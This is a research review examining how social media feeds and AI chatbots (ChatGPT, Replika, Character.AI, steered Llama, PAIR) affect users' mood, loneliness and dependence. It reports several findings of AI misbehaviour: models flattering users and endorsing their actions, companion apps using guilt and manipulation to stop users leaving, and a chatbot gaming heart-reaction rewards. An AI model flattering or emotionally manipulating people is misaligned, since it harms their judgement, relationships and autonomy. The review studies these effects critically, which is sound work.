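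A self-strengthening loop also requires users to change their behaviour, because the feed learns from what they do. Over eight weeks on Bluesky, the engagement feed did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared. According to Kellogg Insight, hardly anyone in the study engaged with toxic or morally charged posts, and small groups at the fringes produced most of that activity. If this is typical, a feed could show a user who rarely engages more and more outrage because other people react to it, while that user's own behaviour and feelings barely affect what the feed shows.

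Experiments with artificial feeds gave a different result. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* describes four studies in which 7,295 participants in total used a simulated social network. Engagement ranking made them overestimate how normal it was to post moral and emotional political content, and this was linked to a greater intention to post it themselves. This is compatible with the earlier result, because people often don't do what they intend to, and posting on a real network has social consequences that a simulation lacks.

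### From mood to browsing and back

An affective loop closes only if a person's mood influences what they see next. In *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health*, Kelly and Sharot (2024) tested this with ordinary web pages. In two studies, people rated their mood before and after browsing freely for 20 or 30 minutes. The researchers used a dictionary of emotional words to score how negative the pages were. People in a worse mood chose slightly more negative pages, and people who read more negative pages felt slightly worse afterwards, even after accounting for their initial mood.

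To test whether mood and the negativity of the pages people read affect each other, Kelly and Sharot ran another experiment with 102 people. Some read two very negative pages, and the others read two neutral ones. Those who read the negative pages reported a clearly worse mood. Everyone then browsed freely for ten minutes, and the people who had read the negative pages chose pages that scored about 30% higher for negativity than the control group's.

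Kelly and Sharot call this a self-reinforcing loop. In the second of their two browsing studies, a person whose mood was one standard deviation below average chose pages about 0.10 standard deviations more negative. Each standard deviation of negativity was associated with a mood 0.09 standard deviations lower afterwards. As a rough estimate from these figures, one cycle of the loop would lower mood by a further 0.009 standard deviations, less than 1% of the original dip.

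The experiment implies a stronger loop. The assigned negative pages were about 2.5 standard deviations more negative than average, and the pages people then chose for themselves were 0.44 more negative than the control group's. If mood falls in proportion to how negative the pages are, the chosen pages would lower it less than a fifth as much as the assigned pages did. In the earlier worked example, a mood sustains itself only if the system adds back more of it at each step than fades. By that standard, browsing alone would make a bad mood last somewhat longer, but would keep it going indefinitely only if the mood faded very slowly.

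Even this may overstate the role of mood. Someone who has just read about a murder might look up the trial out of curiosity, regardless of their mood. The experiment can't distinguish a lingering mood from continued interest in the subject.

It also didn't involve a recommender, and a recommender could make the loop much stronger. Kelly and Sharot suggest that an algorithm trained on someone's past behaviour might keep offering them negative material if they had been choosing it. In the worked example, this would increase the gain. Researchers could test the idea by lowering people's mood and then giving half of them a feed that learns from their clicks and the other half one that doesn't.

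People can also weaken the loop themselves if they know how a page is likely to affect their mood. In another of Kelly and Sharot's experiments, some participants saw search results with labels predicting whether each page would make them feel better or worse. They chose fewer negative pages than participants who saw no labels. In a follow-up with 200 people, mood was better after viewing pages with more positive labels. But everyone in the follow-up saw labels, so it can't establish how much the labels themselves improved mood.

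### Months with a different feed

Stray and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing whether ordinary feeds keep people in a lasting emotional state. From September 2024 to February 2025, their browser extension changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of people in five groups, while a control group kept the platforms' usual ranking. Two of the feeds promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one also demoted insults and outrage. A third added posts that challenged stereotypes about the two parties, a fourth favoured political posts that both sides would value, and the fifth added news.

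Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, though some people should have begun to feel better if their usual feeds had been keeping their mood low. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly in the groups that received extra news or posts that challenged stereotypes. Hostility between the parties fell slightly, by 0.027 standard deviations.

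Industry experience suggests that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, so Stray and colleagues suspect that they measured its effect after users had adjusted. This makes the result more informative than a null result after a week would be. It counts against the idea that ordinary desktop feeds have a large and lasting effect on the average user's well-being.

The result is limited because the extension worked only on desktop computers. Most social media use takes place on phones, so many participants probably kept seeing their usual feeds for much of the day. The number of survey responses also fell from 16,823 at the start to 3,739 in January, although the groups did not differ in how many people dropped out. A general question about well-being could easily miss changes as small and brief as the changes in anger that Piccardi and colleagues measured.

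In earlier trials with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, researchers gave people chronological feeds, fewer reshared posts, or fewer posts from like-minded sources. They also found no effects, but they were looking for changes in political attitudes, so the results don't show whether the feeds affected anyone's mood.

We can learn even less about convergence from the experiments, because their main results are average differences, which don't show whether people's moods became more alike. Piccardi and colleagues may already have the data to check this, since their participants answered an average of about 13 emotion surveys each, including some during the three days before any feeds changed.

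There is better evidence that feeds have lasting effects on political views. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, moved some X users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one, and others the opposite way. Switching the algorithm on changed political attitudes, but switching it off did not reverse this effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. Neither switch significantly affected hostility between the parties.

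A feed algorithm's emotional effects could last without any shift in a person's baseline if the person keeps following the accounts it suggested. Someone who followed a dozen furious accounts at the algorithm's suggestion will still see their posts in a chronological feed. Most experiments that use a chronological feed for comparison have this problem, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge it in their own. Twitter's recommendations had influenced whom users followed long before the study began, so the chronological tweets may already have been angrier than they would have been without the algorithm.

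## Controlled experiments with chatbots

Researchers can give people a chatbot they have never used and decide how it behaves, but some participants have usually used AI in similar ways before. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults before a trial, and a third said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year.

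Most chatbot experiments last a single session, which is long enough to show that a conversation changes what people feel, think or intend. Only the few trials that lasted for weeks can show the effects of daily use.

### Learning a bias from an AI system

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, built a loop between people and an AI system in the laboratory. Their experiments had 1,401 participants in total. The one on emotion went like this:

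1. Fifty people each saw 100 grids of 12 faces, for half a second per grid, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Glickman and Sharot had made the faces by blending sad and happy expressions, so they knew that exactly half the grids were sad. The participants called 53% of them sad.
2. An image-recognition network learned from those 5,000 answers. It then called 65% of a new set of grids sad, although the true share was again half.
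3. Fifty new people judged 150 grids alone and called 49.9% of them sad. For another 300 grids, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own.

When the network's answer differed from theirs, the new participants changed their answer about a third of the time. They also became more likely to answer "sad" before seeing the network's answer, calling 50.7% of the grids sad in the first block of trials with the network and 61.4% in the last. By then they had picked up about three quarters of the network's bias. Another group saw answers from people instead of the network, and their judgements did not shift.

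The network exaggerated the original bias because people's answers were noisy. If a grid says little about how a person will answer, the network can improve its accuracy by predicting the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot checked this by training it on random answers, 53% of which were "sad", and it classified every grid as sad. When they trained it on correct answers, also 53% "sad", its bias stayed at 3 percentage points.

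These results concern how people judge emotion in faces, which is different from how they feel. Someone could learn to see more sadness in faces without becoming sadder. The feedback loop also ran only once, because the network was never trained on the last group's answers. Another round might have increased the bias or left it unchanged.

In a task with moving dots, a biased algorithm increased people's bias about as much as an accurate one increased their accuracy, but people thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. This matters for any study that asks users how a system has affected them.

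### Agreement and the wish to return

Chatbots can also bias how people judge their own behaviour. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers then tested the effects of this agreement in three experiments with 2,405 people.

In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives, such as excluding someone, and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o, assigned at random. One version had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint).

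People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better, and their stated likelihood of using the chatbot again for similar questions was 13% higher.

The experiment is evidence that training on users' ratings would reward flattery. But it measured a judgement and some intentions, not mood, and people who say they would come back may not.

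The study by Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with one that told people they had behaved badly, but did not include a neutral one. Some of the difference between their effects may therefore come from criticism lowering people's opinion of themselves. The researchers explain that adding a neutral chatbot would not easily have solved this, because people often took neutral replies as approval.

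In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. Neither the reply's tone (friendly and humanlike or machine-like) nor its stated source (a person or an AI system) made a difference to how right they felt, although they trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI. Making a sycophantic chatbot sound colder, or labelling it more clearly, would therefore probably not remove the effect.

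### Relief from loneliness, and goodbyes

Loneliness is closer to mood, and a single conversation does seem to relieve it. A review by De Freitas, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), reports that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube, writing in a journal or doing nothing. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by De Freitas and colleagues, tested whether feeling heard matters more to this relief than the chatbot's conversational skill, and the review reports that it does.

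When people used the chatbot daily for a week, they felt the relief again each day, but it did not build up. The equations for mood predict this pattern when the emotional baseline does not change, although a week is too short to rule out a slow change in the baseline.

De Freitas cites another experiment in which daily texting with a randomly chosen peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot. The human pairs had met briefly in person first, which may have given them an advantage.

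Some companion apps also use emotional manipulation when users say goodbye. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues had a GPT model play the user. After the companion had replied four times, the simulated user said something like "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 responses to such farewells from each of six apps and sorted the manipulative ones into six types. Some responses hinted that the user was about to miss something, some implied that leaving would hurt the companion, and others ignored the goodbye. In an example from De Freitas's review, the companion describes grabbing the user's wrist.

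According to the review, five major platforms all used such tactics, which significantly increased engagement in a sample of the general population. De Freitas suggests that a companion's apparent distress triggers the urge to look after someone, in addition to the user's own wish for comfort. People might equally stay out of guilt, curiosity or annoyance, and the extra engagement doesn't show which. His theory can be tested, because it predicts that these appeals will keep people longer if they are already attached to the companion.

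None of this requires a system that adapts, since an app could use the same guilt-inducing line on everybody. How a chatbot ends a conversation also depends on what its developers reward. Meta's chatbot, for example, learned to say goodbye too early because it was trained to earn heart reactions.

### When adaptation makes a chatbot seem less adaptive

Few experiments vary whether a chatbot adapts to its user. Brandt and Wang (2025) did so in *The Adaptation Paradox*, though their chatbot adapted to users' wording instead of their emotions. They had 162 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for ten minutes. For a random half, software counted pronouns, articles and other small words in the user's last five messages and prompted the chatbot to match that style. For the rest, the chatbot had a fixed instruction to be helpful, friendly and moderately formal. Brandt and Wang also randomly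 assigned people to have no avatar for the chatbot, pick one or design their own.

People were more satisfied with the fixed style and found it slightly more personal. They even rated it more adaptive, at 4.14 out of 5 compared with 3.74. Brandt and Wang suggest that the constant small shifts in style made the adaptive chatbot's personality seem incoherent.

That may be right, but the two chatbots differed less than their descriptions suggest. On average, both matched the user's wording equally well, and the adaptive software only kept the match from declining as the conversation went on. A language model responds to how a person writes even without instructions to do so, so it is hard to build a chatbot that doesn't adapt at all. Experiments on adaptation to emotion would have the same difficulty.

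The study measured satisfaction and rapport, not mood, so it can't show whether adaptation changes feelings. It does show that people are poor judges of how much a chatbot adapts to them. Kirk and colleagues similarly found that their warmer chatbots seemed much more personalised than the colder ones, even to people whose chatbot had no access to earlier conversations.

### A month of ChatGPT and three weeks of Replika

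The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran one of the largest multi-week trials. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 981 people used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, one for each combination of three ways of using the chatbot and three kinds of topic.

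Some people typed, some spoke to a neutral, professional voice, and some spoke to a voice whose instructions made it more responsive and expressive. A third of the groups could discuss anything. Another third got a personal prompt each day, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for, and the rest got impersonal ones, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, problematic use, and emotional dependence, defined as needing the chatbot and feeling distressed without it.

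The differences between the groups were small. In an analysis that held daily use constant, people who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. The largest of these differences was in dependence, at 0.11 on a scale from 1 to 5. People with personal prompts were slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than people who chose their own topics.

Holding daily use constant makes even these small differences hard to interpret, because the type of chatbot affected how long people used it. On average, people typed for 4.4 minutes a day but talked to the expressive voice for 6.2. People who typed for ten minutes a day would therefore tend to be keener users than people who talked for ten minutes. If keen users are more prone to dependence, comparing these two groups would make voice look safer than it is. Random assignment doesn't prevent this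 bias when the analysis compares only people with similar use.

The best-known result of the trial is that people who used ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end, spent less time with other people, and showed more dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers accounted for their first scores. But the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use. A man whose relationship broke up in the second week might well have talked to ChatGPT more and felt lonelier, and adjusting for his first score would not account for the break-up. To find out whether heavy use causes loneliness, researchers would have to ask a random half of participants to use the chatbot for longer.

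Participants in this trial also used the chatbot fairly lightly. The average was 5.3 minutes a day and the maximum was under 28, so the results provide little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours. The first measurement of dependence came after a week of use, so the starting level included any dependence that developed in that week.

Across all the groups, loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did time spent with other people. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues warn that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

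In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with the companion app Replika or to play word games, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Overall, Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships.

This null result rules out only fairly large effects. With roughly 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would often miss a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. The result is also compatible with the relief that De Freitas reports, because the loneliness questionnaire measures how often people feel a certain way, and someone who feels better for half an hour each evening may still give the same answer.

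Among the Replika users, Guingrich and Graziano found that people with a stronger wish for company tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and that those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their social lives. The researchers propose that the wish for company leads people to see the chatbot as humanlike, which in turn leads to the social effects. However, they didn't randomise either the wish or the perception, and their main measure of impact counted helpful and harmful effects alike, so a high score could mean that the chatbot had brought a user closer to his sister or that it had kept him from seeing her.

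### Warmth in measured doses

Kirk and colleagues varied a chatbot's warmth by changing the model's internal computation. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers that can be added to or subtracted from those lists. Adding it makes the model's replies more relationship-seeking, and subtracting it makes them less so. By adding different amounts to Llama-3.1-70B, they made five versions of the chatbot. At a strength of −1 it was cold and formal, at 0 it was the ordinary model, and at +1 it was highly sociable, displaying emotion and claiming lived experience. Users can't talk a chatbot out of steered behavior as easily as they can get it to ignore an instruction.

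The 2,028 participants each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Besides the dose, the researchers randomised whether people discussed emotional topics or British politics, and whether the chatbot could see their earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had just one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

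| What people rated | Average difference | How it changed |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | the difference shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | fell in all groups, and faster with warmer chatbots |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | rose in all groups, and faster with warmer chatbots |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | compared at the end, allowing for the starting level |
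| How helpful the chatbot was | +0.2, not significant | no significant change in the difference |

Addiction researchers distinguish *liking* something, the pleasure it gives, from *wanting* it, the drive to have more. Kirk and colleagues argue that liking and wanting diverged here, because people found the warmer chatbots less engaging over the weeks but grew sadder about parting from them. This would help explain how a system could keep people coming back without making them feel better.

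The averages support the argument only partly. Sadness rose mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose their daily chats, and people can be sad to lose something without being dependent on it. The researchers also classified participants individually and found that 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. About a quarter would have done so if liking and wanting had each drifted up or down at random.

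The randomised comparison is more persuasive. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one extra person showed a pattern of wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. When people also discussed emotional topics, there was one extra person for every 11. Warmth therefore seems to make this pattern more common, but it is uncertain how many of these people were developing a real problem.

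Liking, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a warmth dose of about +0.5 and were lower at +1, perhaps because extravagant claims of feeling put people off. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 corresponds to about +0.28, where more warmth still increased all three. A company that trained its chatbot to please people would therefore have a reason to make it warmer, but only up to about +0.5.

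To avoid relying only on questionnaires, Kirk and colleagues let people choose at the end whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. The 44% who did had reported much more sadness about parting than those who didn't. But a goodbye evidently didn't always express affection, because people also said goodbye unusually often to the coldest version, and 16% of them felt worse afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% for the other versions.

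This trial also measured mood before and after every conversation. People felt 2.5 points more positive after chatting with a warmer version than with a colder one, adjusting for their mood beforehand. Assuming linear trends, this benefit shrank from about 3.3 points in the first session to about 1.8 in the last. Arousal declined over the month whichever version people used.

The chatbots' warmth had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety or general well-being by the end of the study. The estimated difference was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations, which makes this null result far more informative than the one for Replika. However, the study compared warm chatbots with cold ones, so it can't show whether talking to a chatbot every day, warm or cold, improved or harmed people's well-being.

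The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. After a month, the emotional health of people who discussed their emotions was 0.06 standard deviations lower than that of people who discussed politics. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the politics group had improved and the emotions group had not changed. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the emotions group missed a benefit rather than being directly harmed. But they did not randomly assign people to the month-long trial or the single conversation, so the participants in each may have differed from the start.

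### Chatbots that are supposed to change moods

In the trials so far, any change in mood was a side effect of a chatbot's style or topic. Other chatbots are meant to change moods, and their users want them to. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested PAIR, a chatbot that completes every phase of the affective loop. The user describes an event and rates their valence, arousal and sense of control on nine-point scales. PAIR uses the language model Claude Opus 4.8 to estimate the same three things from the user's words. It then picks one of four kinds of advice: changing the situation, turning attention elsewhere, thinking about the problem differently, or managing the reaction itself, for instance by breathing deeply. After about ten turns, the user rates their feelings again.

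Nineteen people used PAIR for 14 days and completed 1,093 sessions. How much their mood changed depended on where it started:

| Feeling before the conversation | Change in valence | Change in arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious (unpleasant, high arousal) | +1.88 | −0.55 |
| Dejected (unpleasant, low arousal) | +1.21 | +0.78 |
| Excited (pleasant, high arousal) | +0.16 | +0.07 |
| Calm (pleasant, low arousal) | +0.30 | +0.91 |

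With PAIR, anxious users became calmer, dejected users became more energetic, and contented users changed little. Much of this pattern could have appeared without a chatbot, as feelings returned toward their baseline. Anxious and dejected users had also just retold an upsetting event, which may have made them feel worse for a few minutes. Half the sessions lasted less than three minutes, and in the forum-reading studies by Garcia and colleagues, half of a passing change in valence faded in about two minutes.

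The return to baseline doesn't explain everything, because it should have lowered arousal in people who started out excited, and their arousal didn't fall. Arousal rose slightly on average across all sessions, so the conversations themselves may have been mildly stimulating. The study had no control group and randomised nothing, so it can't show how much of the change PAIR caused. It would have helped a great deal to have some participants describe an event, wait three minutes and rate their mood again.

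People's sense that PAIR understood them was almost unrelated to how accurately it estimated their feelings. Its estimates of valence correlated fairly well with users' own ratings (0.67), but its estimates of arousal correlated poorly (0.24). Users felt understood when PAIR asked questions and acknowledged their feelings before giving advice. Their mood also improved slightly more in sessions where they felt better understood, though the improved mood may have led them to rate PAIR's understanding more highly.

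Therapy chatbots also aim to change how users feel, but over a longer period. In a trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot for mental health, people used it daily for four weeks and then whenever they wished for another four. For therapy to succeed, patients should also stay better after they stop using the chatbot. If it cheered someone up only while he kept talking to it, a company selling subscriptions would benefit, but a clinician would consider the treatment incomplete.

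The evidence on lasting benefits is weak. Quan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials of AI support that found significant short-term reductions in symptoms of depression and anxiety but no significant long-term ones. Most of the trials had no follow-up beyond eight weeks, so it is unclear whether the benefits faded or researchers had too little data to detect them. Another meta-analysis found that conversational agents reduced symptoms without significantly improving overall well-being.

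In a more encouraging six-week study that De Freitas describes, university students who received a wellness companion reported better emotional and general well-being than students who did not. But the comparison group received no substitute for the app, so some of the benefit could have come from the attention or from expecting the app to work.

### Adaptation to emotion, and life after the chatbot

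None of these experiments randomly varied whether a chatbot adapted to its user's emotions while keeping everything else the same. Kirk and colleagues' steering set a level of warmth that stayed constant whatever the user's mood, so it was more like the fixed tone in the worked example than the system that amplifies moods. The expressive voice in Fang and colleagues' trial was more responsive, but it also had a different intonation and said different things, and any of these differences could have affected users.

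Giving a chatbot access to earlier conversations comes closer to testing adaptation, since the chatbot can adjust to what a person has revealed over several weeks. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, this made people see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend but had no effect on how much they liked it or on their well-being. This is mild evidence against a strong effect of personalisation. It is weaker evidence about adaptation to emotion, because a chatbot without a memory can still respond to the mood someone expresses in the current conversation.

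PAIR would be well suited to a direct test of whether matching advice to a user's mood matters. The software could choose the kind of advice from the user's own estimated mood for half its users, and from a stranger's for the other half. Both groups would get the same mix of advice, but only the first would get advice matched to their moods. In the existing data, valence improved by similar amounts after all four kinds of advice. This might mean that matching matters little, or that PAIR usually matched advice to users well.

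Researchers know even less about whether people's moods shift back after they stop using a chatbot, as the theory predicts. Kirk and colleagues questioned people a month after a single conversation and found no effect on their well-being or their desire for AI companionship. Guingrich and Graziano checked four weeks after their trial whether people were still using Replika or playing the word games, which tests for a habit but not for a change in mood.

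Researchers in the month-long trials took their final measurements just as the daily conversations were ending. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants were saddest about losing the chatbot at that point. Asking them the same questions two weeks later would have shown whether they still missed it.

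## Surveys that follow chatbot users for months

Few chatbot trials last longer than a month or two. Surveys can follow people for a year while they use whatever chatbots they like, but researchers don't control who uses one or how much, so cause and effect are harder to separate.

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn surveyed 2,149 adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over 12 months. Each time, people reported how emotionally isolated from others they had felt and how often in the past four months they had used chatbots for social purposes, such as companionship or advice on life decisions. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, people who felt more isolated in one survey tended to report more social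 chatbot use in the next. People who used chatbots more also tended to report more isolation in the next survey.

The evidence that chatbot use deepens isolation is weaker than the evidence that isolated people turn to chatbots. Folk and Dunn also measured people's broader sense of social connection. People who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a later decline in connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says that social connection is a more stable part of people's self-image and that she would expect any changes to be subtle. The result for isolation could also be partly due to chance. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory, and an effect that appears in only one of two related measures needs to be replicated. Fewer than half of the participants completed all four surveys.

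### Telling the two directions apart

Researchers usually separate the two directions with a *cross-lagged* model, which predicts each measure from earlier values of both. Leaving out constants:

isolation in May = a × isolation in January + b × chatbot use in January

chatbot use in May = c × chatbot use in January + d × isolation in January

Suppose Ann and Ben both rate their isolation as 5 out of 10 in January, but only Ann uses a chatbot. If people like Ann average 5.4 in May and people like Ben average 5.0, then b is positive. Differences in isolation in January can't explain this, because both groups started at 5. To estimate d, the model compares chatbot use in May among people who used chatbots equally in January but differed in how isolated they felt then.

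The model can't rule out a cause that affects chatbot use first and isolation later. Ann's marriage may have been failing in January, when she talked to the chatbot about it, and the separation in March may have left her isolated by May. Folk and Dunn tried to account for this by asking about break-ups, relocations and other major events. None of these was followed by a rise in chatbot use, so they probably don't explain the result, although a marriage can be failing for a long time before there is an event to report.

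Lasting differences between people can also make the model's results misleading. A shy man might feel isolated and use chatbots all year without either affecting the other. A single rating measures his general isolation imprecisely, so his chatbot use adds information about it. In the model, his use in January would therefore help predict his isolation in May.

A *random-intercept* model deals with such differences by comparing each person with their own average across all the surveys. Ann's answers then link chatbot use to isolation only if she feels more isolated than usual after using a chatbot more than usual. *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* applied this method to 1,923 Dutch adults aged 55 and over, surveyed four times in about ten years. More social internet use was followed by slightly less loneliness, with a standardised effect of −0.07,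 but loneliness was not followed by a change in internet use. The method can therefore detect an effect in one direction and not the other, but it can't rule out causes that change over time, such as Ann's failing marriage.

The random-intercept model also needs a lot of data. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times, but this model failed to produce a usable result, so the study relied on a simpler one. Students who felt more supported by AI in the second survey were less lonely in the third. But feeling supported by AI also predicted more social anxiety in the following survey, and this anxiety predicted more loneliness. Without the stricter model, it is hard to know how much of this reflects lasting differences between shy and outgoing students.

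Surveys four months apart also miss brief changes in mood, so an effect that lasts from one survey to the next probably involves something that changes more slowly, such as a habit or a neglected friendship.

### Who seeks companionship on Character.AI

Only 26% to 30% of Folk and Dunn's participants used chatbots socially at any given time. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, where people chat with characters that they or others have created. The researchers measured everything at one time (a cross-sectional design), so none of the results shows what came first.

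The well-being score was the average of six ratings from 1 to 7, covering life satisfaction, good feelings, bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging. Only 11.8% of users gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, although 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Those who used them mainly for companionship scored 0.48 points lower on well-being than other users with the same intensity of use.

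Among users who came mainly for reasons other than companionship, each standard deviation of intensity went with a well-being score 0.30 points higher. Among companionship users, the difference was about zero (0.30 − 0.31), so heavy users were about as well off as light ones. The higher well-being of the other heavy users may not have come from the chatbots. The intensity scale includes pride in telling people about using chatbots, which may be easier for people who are happy with their lives.

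Companionship users differed more clearly from other users in how self-disclosure, or willingness to share personal matters, related to their scores. Each additional standard deviation of self-disclosure went with a score 0.30 points lower among companionship users and a slightly higher score among other users. Confiding in a chatbot might be harmful, but people with more troubles also have more to confide. In the chats that 237 users donated, the most personal conversations were often about emotional distress, and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. The differences in intensity and self-disclosure also depend on the roughly 130 people who named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. Neither difference was significant when Zhang and colleagues classified users by how they described their relationships with chatbots.

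People with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to use chatbots for companionship, and more willing to disclose personal matters. But companionship use was linked to lower well-being to about the same extent however many close friends and relatives people had. It didn't seem to make up for a lack of friends or to be especially bad for people with few.

*AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, says that intense use went with poor well-being among people with small social networks, but the paper's estimates show the opposite. Each standard-deviation increase in intensity went with a well-being score 0.25 points higher for someone with an average-sized network and 0.36 points higher for someone whose network was one standard deviation smaller.

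Other cross-sectional surveys have mixed results. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that older adults in Guangzhou who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who didn't, especially if they had little human contact. But among these users, those who were more emotionally dependent on AI were lonelier. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) found that among 467 people who used AI socially, those with a closer bond to their AI felt much more cared for and connected, but their general loneliness differed only slightly from that of other users. A chatbot may therefore meet someone's need for closeness without reducing their general loneliness.

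### The same platform a year later

The Character.AI researchers also invited users back after about a year, and 439 of 1,182 returned. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) concludes that sustained companionship lowers well-being by reducing time with other people, but its longitudinal evidence for this is weak. How intensely people used chatbots at the start had no significant direct link to their well-being a year later, after adjusting for their initial well-being and current use (standardised estimate −0.03, p = 0.51).

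Early use did predict later use. People who were using chatbots more at the follow-up also had lower well-being and spent less time with others in person, but these links come from the follow-up survey alone. The researchers hadn't measured in-person time at the start, so they couldn't show that it had fallen. An event during the year, such as the loss of a close friend, could have led people to use chatbots more, feel worse and see others less. The estimated effect through in-person time was also tiny, with well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower for each additional standard deviation of chatbot use.

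Zhang and colleagues simulated people's chatbot use between the two surveys to check whether the timing mattered. The link between chatbot use and lower well-being remained, but it weakened as the simulated use moved closer to what people had reported at the start. Their models also don't test whether people with low well-being later used chatbots more, so they cover only one direction of the possible loop.

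Chatbots could still plausibly displace human contact. In a three-week randomised trial, Guingrich and Graziano found no significant effect of companion chatbot use on social health, but that may be too short a time for friendships to fade. Chatbots can also encourage human contact. In a study that Dunn describes, people who used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to go on to have it in person than people who used AI for something unrelated. Surveys that count only minutes or messages would not distinguish between these two uses.

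Of the 439 people who answered the second survey a year later, 108 (about a quarter) had stopped using chatbots. Those who had used Character.AI intensely were more likely to continue, but those who had come for companionship or disclosed a lot were not. This is some evidence against the idea that companionship itself makes chatbots hard to quit. However, intense users were also less likely to answer the second survey, so the most dependent users may be missing from these results.

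The people who quit could help test the theory that moods return toward their earlier levels after someone stops using a system. The main analysis counts them as having zero engagement, which mixes the effect of quitting with differences among people who stayed. Comparing changes in well-being between those who quit and those who stayed would be more informative, although people may quit because their lives have already improved.

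### Posts before and after a companion

Researchers can use online posts to see what people were like before they started using an AI companion, without recruiting them. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, identified 3,451 Reddit users who wrote about "my Replika" or "my Rep", and collected their posts from the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika community. For comparison, they collected posts from users of general chatbots such as ChatGPT, users of voice assistants, and people who had not posted about AI assistants.

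The researchers matched Replika users with other people who, judging by their characteristics, had been similarly likely to become users, then compared how each group changed. For example, if expressions of loneliness rose from 20 to 30 per 10,000 words among Replika users and from 20 to 24 in the matched group, the estimated effect would be 10 − 4, or 6 per 10,000 words. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, removes any trend that both groups share.

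Replika users began to write more about grief and other people, but also used more language associated with loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. Yuan and colleagues call these effects mixed and consider the increase in grief-related language a possible benefit, since people may have found it easier to express their grief. But a bereavement shortly before joining could also lead someone both to try Replika and to write more sadly, and the matching might not account for it.

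The starting date is another problem. Someone may use Replika for months before posting about it, so the "before" period can include use of the app. The "after" period begins when the person joins a community where others discuss loneliness and attachment, and some of the change could come from that community. Also, as in the Facebook experiment, words are an imperfect guide to mood.

Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 people who used companion chatbots. Some had practised social skills with a chatbot or found it easier to express themselves, while others described relying on it too much and withdrawing from people. The interviews don't establish how common either experience is.

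### Meeting support by accident

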